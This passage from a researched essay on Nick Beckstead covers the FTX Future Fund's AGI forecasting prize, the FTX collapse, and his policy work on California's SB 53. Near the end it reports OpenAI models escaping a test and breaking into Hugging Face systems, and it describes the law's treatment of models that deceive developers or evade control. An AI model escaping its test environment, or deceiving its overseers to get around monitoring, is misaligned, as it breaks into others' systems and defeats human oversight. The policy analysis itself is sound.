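AI received only about $20 million of the first $132 million, less than biosecurity or effective altruism, although the team considered AI the development most likely to transform humanity's future this century. On 23 September 2022, the fund offered large sums to anyone who could change its mind about AI (*Future Fund Worldview Prize*, EA Forum, 2022). Beckstead's thesis had depended on probabilities that were his own judgments, and the contest was an attempt to correct such judgments before the fund used them to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars.

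The contest concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the announcement, Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which computer programs can do every job a human can, for $25 an hour or less. Under this definition, AGI has arrived when AI systems transform the world as profoundly as that would, even if they don't take over every job. Human extinction would count automatically.

| Proposition | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
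|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

According to a footnote, these probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of the team or its funders. He called them fair betting odds, meaning he would be roughly indifferent to which side of a bet he took at those odds.

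Beckstead's 15% estimate for catastrophe drew on an analysis by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose final figure he thought perhaps somewhat low. The worry is that AI systems might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend, and might gain power until people could no longer control them. In estimating when AGI might arrive, Beckstead started from his belief that computers will eventually be able to do whatever brains can do. He was extremely unsure how much computing power this would take, with guesses ranging from what a brain uses to a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less than evolution used. Progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had persuaded him to move far from his other estimates.

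He described his forecast as roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end of the century. If the 60% is spread over the years to 2100 in this shape, it gives about 20% by 2043, as he said, and about 41% by 2070. Multiplying 41% by 15% gives a roughly 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe through loss of control. Beckstead did not publish the 6% figure, but it follows from those he did, and it is 60,000 times the one-in-a-million change in risk that he had treated as worthwhile in his thesis. Someone who accepts it can take AI seriously without any argument about tiny probabilities, though the effect of a single grant may still be tiny.

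None of the three forecasts can be judged right or wrong as of December 2026. AI systems now do a great deal of skilled work, but they have not transformed the economy on the scale the definition requires, and the deadlines are decades away. Beckstead's trapezoid gave AGI only about a 4% chance of arriving by now, so its absence is weak evidence against the forecast. The catastrophe estimate may never be cleanly testable, because it applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, sets no deadline for the catastrophe, and could not be checked after human extinction. Hardware and algorithms have so far kept improving, which was one assumption behind the dates. The speed of progress since 2022 is also evidence against his reluctance to move towards earlier dates, though it is not conclusive.

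The fund would judge the entries itself, so contestants had to persuade people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that AI mattered. Beckstead tried to reduce this problem with a second panel, made up of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events over shorter periods. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would receive at least $200,000. The fund also offered prizes of $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference or critique on one of the questions, and at least six smaller awards.

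The contest was due to close on 23 December. After the collapse, Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid, and he later advised entrants to use their work in a contest run by his former employer, Open Philanthropy. That contest accepted anything published since the day the original one opened, and offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than half of a single $500,000 prize in the original contest (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

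### Resignation and repayment

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignations the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day. Beckstead signed the resignation statement with Aschenbrenner, Ramakrishnan, MacAskill and Avital Balwit, who had joined the fund that summer. They wrote that they were devastated that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. They condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders, but did not yet know whether there had been any.

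More than $8 billion of customers' money had disappeared. Federal prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' deposits on trading, investments, political donations and charity. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

In 2022, some projects at Effective Ventures, a large recipient, spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not sent, so they were drawing on the charities' general reserves. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, calls this "a clear mistake" in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The British charity set aside the FTX money it still held, about £3.3 million and $300,000.

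The two charities agreed to return everything they had received in 2022 from FTX and its foundation. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* of December 2023, they paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, of which about $4.2 million came from the British charity. They used the FTX money they still held and covered what they had already spent with donations from other donors who had agreed to this use.

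### What Beckstead knew, and what he had heard

There is good evidence that Beckstead did not know about the fraud. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities, including their trustees, had known. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, said his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. He also said that Ellison, Wang and Singh, who had all pleaded guilty, testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. The Future Fund had named the same four people as its donors. Effective Ventures paid for the investigation and has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check it, but the testimony supports its finding.

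Whether Beckstead should have been more careful is a separate question. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* described a 2018 revolt at Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried had founded with money from effective altruist donors. Four executives asked him to resign that April. A document they prepared for the meeting accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and said he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to resign, and they left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

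Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder, and others had warned Beckstead, MacAskill and Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of the firm despite promising otherwise, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. A senior member of the movement, who learned of the warnings afterwards, said that Beckstead and MacAskill both had "significant amounts of evidence that Sam was not ethically good". Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing the investigation then under way.

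Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported, citing one source, that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. The article did not mention Beckstead, so it is evidence about the Centre but not about him.

In his defence, none of the people who gave the warnings claimed to have reported a specific crime or foreseen the fraud, which prosecutors dated from 2019. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which she had run, and the revolt could look to outsiders like an ordinary quarrel at a new company. Robinson doubts that even the stricter donor checks that Effective Ventures later adopted would have exposed FTX, and thinks that would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

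These points explain why nobody at the fund detected a fraud, but the warnings would have mattered even without one. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had and kept no clear record of its trades. Anyone who had heard even part of this had reason to ask how FTX kept its accounts before encouraging dozens of charities to plan around its money. A cautious funder could also have promised only what the foundation already held in cash. This would not have stopped the estate from reclaiming grants, but it would have spared people from planning around payments that never came. No public source shows what checks Beckstead made before he took the job, or whether he asked for such safeguards and failed to get them, so the published evidence does not support a harsher judgement.

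Some members of the movement have asked for a public investigation into what its leaders knew about Bankman-Fried's character. Robinson opposes one. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, and he expects people with relevant information to speak only in confidence, which would leave the findings too vague to restore trust. He may be right about the difficulty, but the public still has only the finding about fraud and no answer about the warnings.

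### Leaving Effective Ventures

From November 2022, Beckstead took no part in decisions about FTX on either Effective Ventures board. The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, opened an inquiry into the British charity that December. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX grants, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it also found that two trustees were connected to FTX, one as the foundation's chief executive, and that it was unclear at any given time whether they were acting for the charity or the foundation. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse.

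Beckstead, who had helped found the British charity, left both boards on 23 August 2023. Colleagues praised his judgement and kindness when Effective Ventures announced his departure. He said he could not contribute enough while he had to stay out of so much of the boards' business, at a time when they especially needed engaged members. He did not mention the warnings. A commenter below the announcement asked why, in that case, he had stayed for more than nine months after the collapse, and why the charities had not treated replacing him as urgent. Nobody replied there. Every other trustee from the time of the collapse has since left, and Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into independent organisations and close down.

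## AI policy work and the Secure AI Project

After he resigned from the FTX Future Fund, Beckstead consulted on AI safety and governance projects and served as Policy Lead at the Center for AI Safety. The center, a non-profit, had persuaded several hundred AI experts to sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In February 2025 he wrote that he had recently founded and was leading the Secure AI Project. He did not say when he held the two earlier jobs or why he made the moves.

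The Secure AI Project wants the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers to have stronger incentives to reduce risk. Its best-documented work is on SB 53, a 2025 California law. The California Legislature (2025) lists the project as one of the bill's three sponsors, along with the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs a bill and works with its author to pass it.

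The record of that campaign includes almost nothing in Beckstead's own words. When Encode AI (2025) announced the main version of the bill, Thomas Woodside, the Secure AI Project's co-founder and senior policy adviser, spoke for the organisation. The organisation made its detailed case in a joint letter to the legislature. These statements give the organisation's position but don't show how Beckstead weighs the arguments.

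### The veto of SB 1047

SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it was defeated. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was one of its sponsors. The legislature's later account of SB 1047 does not mention Beckstead, so his role, if any, is unclear.

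The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out what the bill would have done. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditors' standards. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

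Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards to even their most basic uses. He also wanted rules based on stronger evidence. He asked a group of experts for recommendations, and in June 2025 they proposed an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders would have ways to check those disclosures.

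SB 53 began as a small bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The Secure AI Project was already a sponsor then, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. On 9 July, shortly after the United States Senate voted 99–1 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI, Wiener added the transparency rules that became the bill's core (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The state Assembly passed the final version 45–7 in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

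Three of the bill's registered supporters had received grants that Beckstead made or investigated: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute. But the coalition extended well beyond his old network to include California's labour federation, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Anthropic, which develops frontier models.

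### What the law requires

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the bill's duties fall on large frontier developers.

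A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, whether it uses outside evaluators, and what it does about models that might evade oversight inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. If the company changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

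A frontier developer must publish a report whenever it releases a new model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

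The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

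Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
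- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Finally, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

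### From July to September

The bill's 8 July draft had no revenue threshold and left the size of the penalty blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) filled in both at its hearing on 16 July and added independent audits. Amendments in early September removed or weakened most of the committee's additions.

| Provision | July 2025 draft, with committee amendments | Signed law |
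|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower cover | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |
| Loss of control is an incident if it causes | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death or injury |
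| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last row became stricter. The signed law's penalties are more lenient towards the worst offenders but potentially harsher towards careless ones. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The first such violation carried a maximum of $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a maximum of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to correct it. The signed law sets a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and allows no period for correction. For a company just above the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

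The loss of protection for contractors matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. The committee noted in September that the new protections no longer cover these people or outside auditors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes that narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is too strong for ordinary employees, since California's general whistleblower law still protects them when they report a violation of SB 53. But the general law may not help an employee who sees a danger that breaks no law, the gap Newsom's experts had wanted to close.

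In their July letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies defended two provisions that were later dropped. One would have required companies to explain why they decided to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The other would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology changed. Instead, the Department of Technology now recommends updates each year, and the legislature must pass a law to adopt them.

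Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The two accounts are compatible, because industry groups were pressing for many of these changes and Newsom had already vetoed one bill. The sponsors may have had to choose between this law and none, though nobody can tell whether Newsom would have signed a version with audits.

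### Too much or too little

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. In July they compared publishing a company's cybersecurity practices to a bank putting a plan of its security cameras online. In September, after many concessions, they still objected that a paperwork error could cost $1 million and that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. They also said companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

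The final text addresses some of these objections. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, amend an incident report later, and meet the reporting duty with the model cards they already publish. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The critics' better objection was that revenue is a poor measure of danger. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with far fewer resources than its American rivals, and they could quote Newsom's own experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. SB 53 covers smaller companies that cross the computing threshold, but it imposes only its lighter duties on them, and the attorney general can seek the civil penalty only from large companies.

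Companies also feared having to follow different rules in each state. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Anthropic (2025) shared the concern and preferred federal rules, but endorsed SB 53 because it did not expect Washington to agree on them soon enough.

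In reply to the complaint about burden, the sponsors said the largest developers had already promised to do most of this voluntarily. The bill only required them to describe their methods and follow them, and did not dictate which methods to use. The letter cites hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks to the public now. None of it depends on Beckstead's argument about the far future, so a reader who cares only about people already alive could accept all of it.

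That reply invites the opposite criticism, that the law changes little if companies were already doing these things. Anthropic answered that competition gives companies a growing reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a legal duty stops them from doing so quietly. This is a real benefit, but it depends on somebody noticing when a company breaks its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom himself saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

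ARI is right about this. The experts' phrase was "trust but verify", and the legislature removed the main means of verification when it removed the audits. An auditor would have had access to a company's internal records and sent the attorney general a summary each year. Without one, the state sees only what the company chooses to write and what employees are willing to risk reporting. The law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since it can break only the promises it has made. Publishing the framework discourages this because researchers and journalists can compare companies' promises, but they cannot see whether companies keep them.

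### The law's first test

By August 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The sponsors had cited an AI system acting outside its developer's control as one of the dangers. Yet California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

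Under the final wording, a break-in that injures nobody is not a reportable loss of control, and if it does less than $1 billion of damage, it is not a catastrophe either. It would then be reportable only if it involved deceiving the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The July draft would have counted a loss of control that caused any amount of financial or property damage, so OpenAI might well have had to report the breach. The sponsors had praised that draft's list of incidents as "tightly defined", and the legislature then narrowed it further. The missing audits made no difference, since they would not have started until 2030.

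Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill required safeguards before training, which might have made the escape less likely, though nobody can show that they would have. The legislature could fix the reporting gap more simply by restoring the July wording, without reviving SB 1047.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company under investigation has an obvious interest in appearing cooperative, so the test of its commitment will be which specific amendments it supports. Still, the request makes it harder for other companies to argue that SB 53 already requires too much.

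Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*). If officials are right that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, a case under SB 53 would need another basis, such as a failure to follow its own framework or a misleading statement about risk. The framework could matter a great deal here, because the state can enforce what a company says in it about its own safety practices.

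The public will have a little more to judge by from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start producing a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither summary will identify companies. If the Hugging Face breach is typical, the incident summary may also leave out the events people most want to know about.

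### Other states and Washington

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it (FPF, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that are also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws. But New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53, so SB 53 can only have influenced the RAISE Act's later stages.

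If other governments keep copying the first laws, SB 53 could have a lasting effect out of proportion to its modest terms, which is roughly what Beckstead's thesis meant by a trajectory change. The Carnegie report supports part of this. It expects California's early decisions about carrying out the law to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says the state needs stronger independent assessment and better information about serious incidents, the two areas in which the legislature had cut the bill most. Its favourable view of the general approach should carry somewhat less weight because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead the expert group that proposed that approach. He has since joined Anthropic, and two of the other writers now work at Coefficient Giving, Beckstead's former employer.

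Congress could still override all of this. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead if that rule is at least roughly as strict. The 99–1 vote in 2025 removed one threat but did not stop Congress from trying again. In November 2026 three members of the House published an outline for a broad federal law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). How any such law affected SB 53 would depend on whether it set a minimum that states could exceed or replaced their rules. ARI's criticism is most serious in the second case, because if Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the narrow definition of an incident and the lack of audits would apply nationwide and California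 could no longer correct them.

California is considering going much further than SB 53, which lets a company develop models as fast as it likes, provided it discloses how it manages the risks and follows its own framework. Bonta and a state senator are proposing a bill to slow the development of AI with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits". These would give the state a say in how fast companies develop models. Senator Josh Becker has announced what appears to be the same bill, and says it would make safety keep pace with innovation (Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*).
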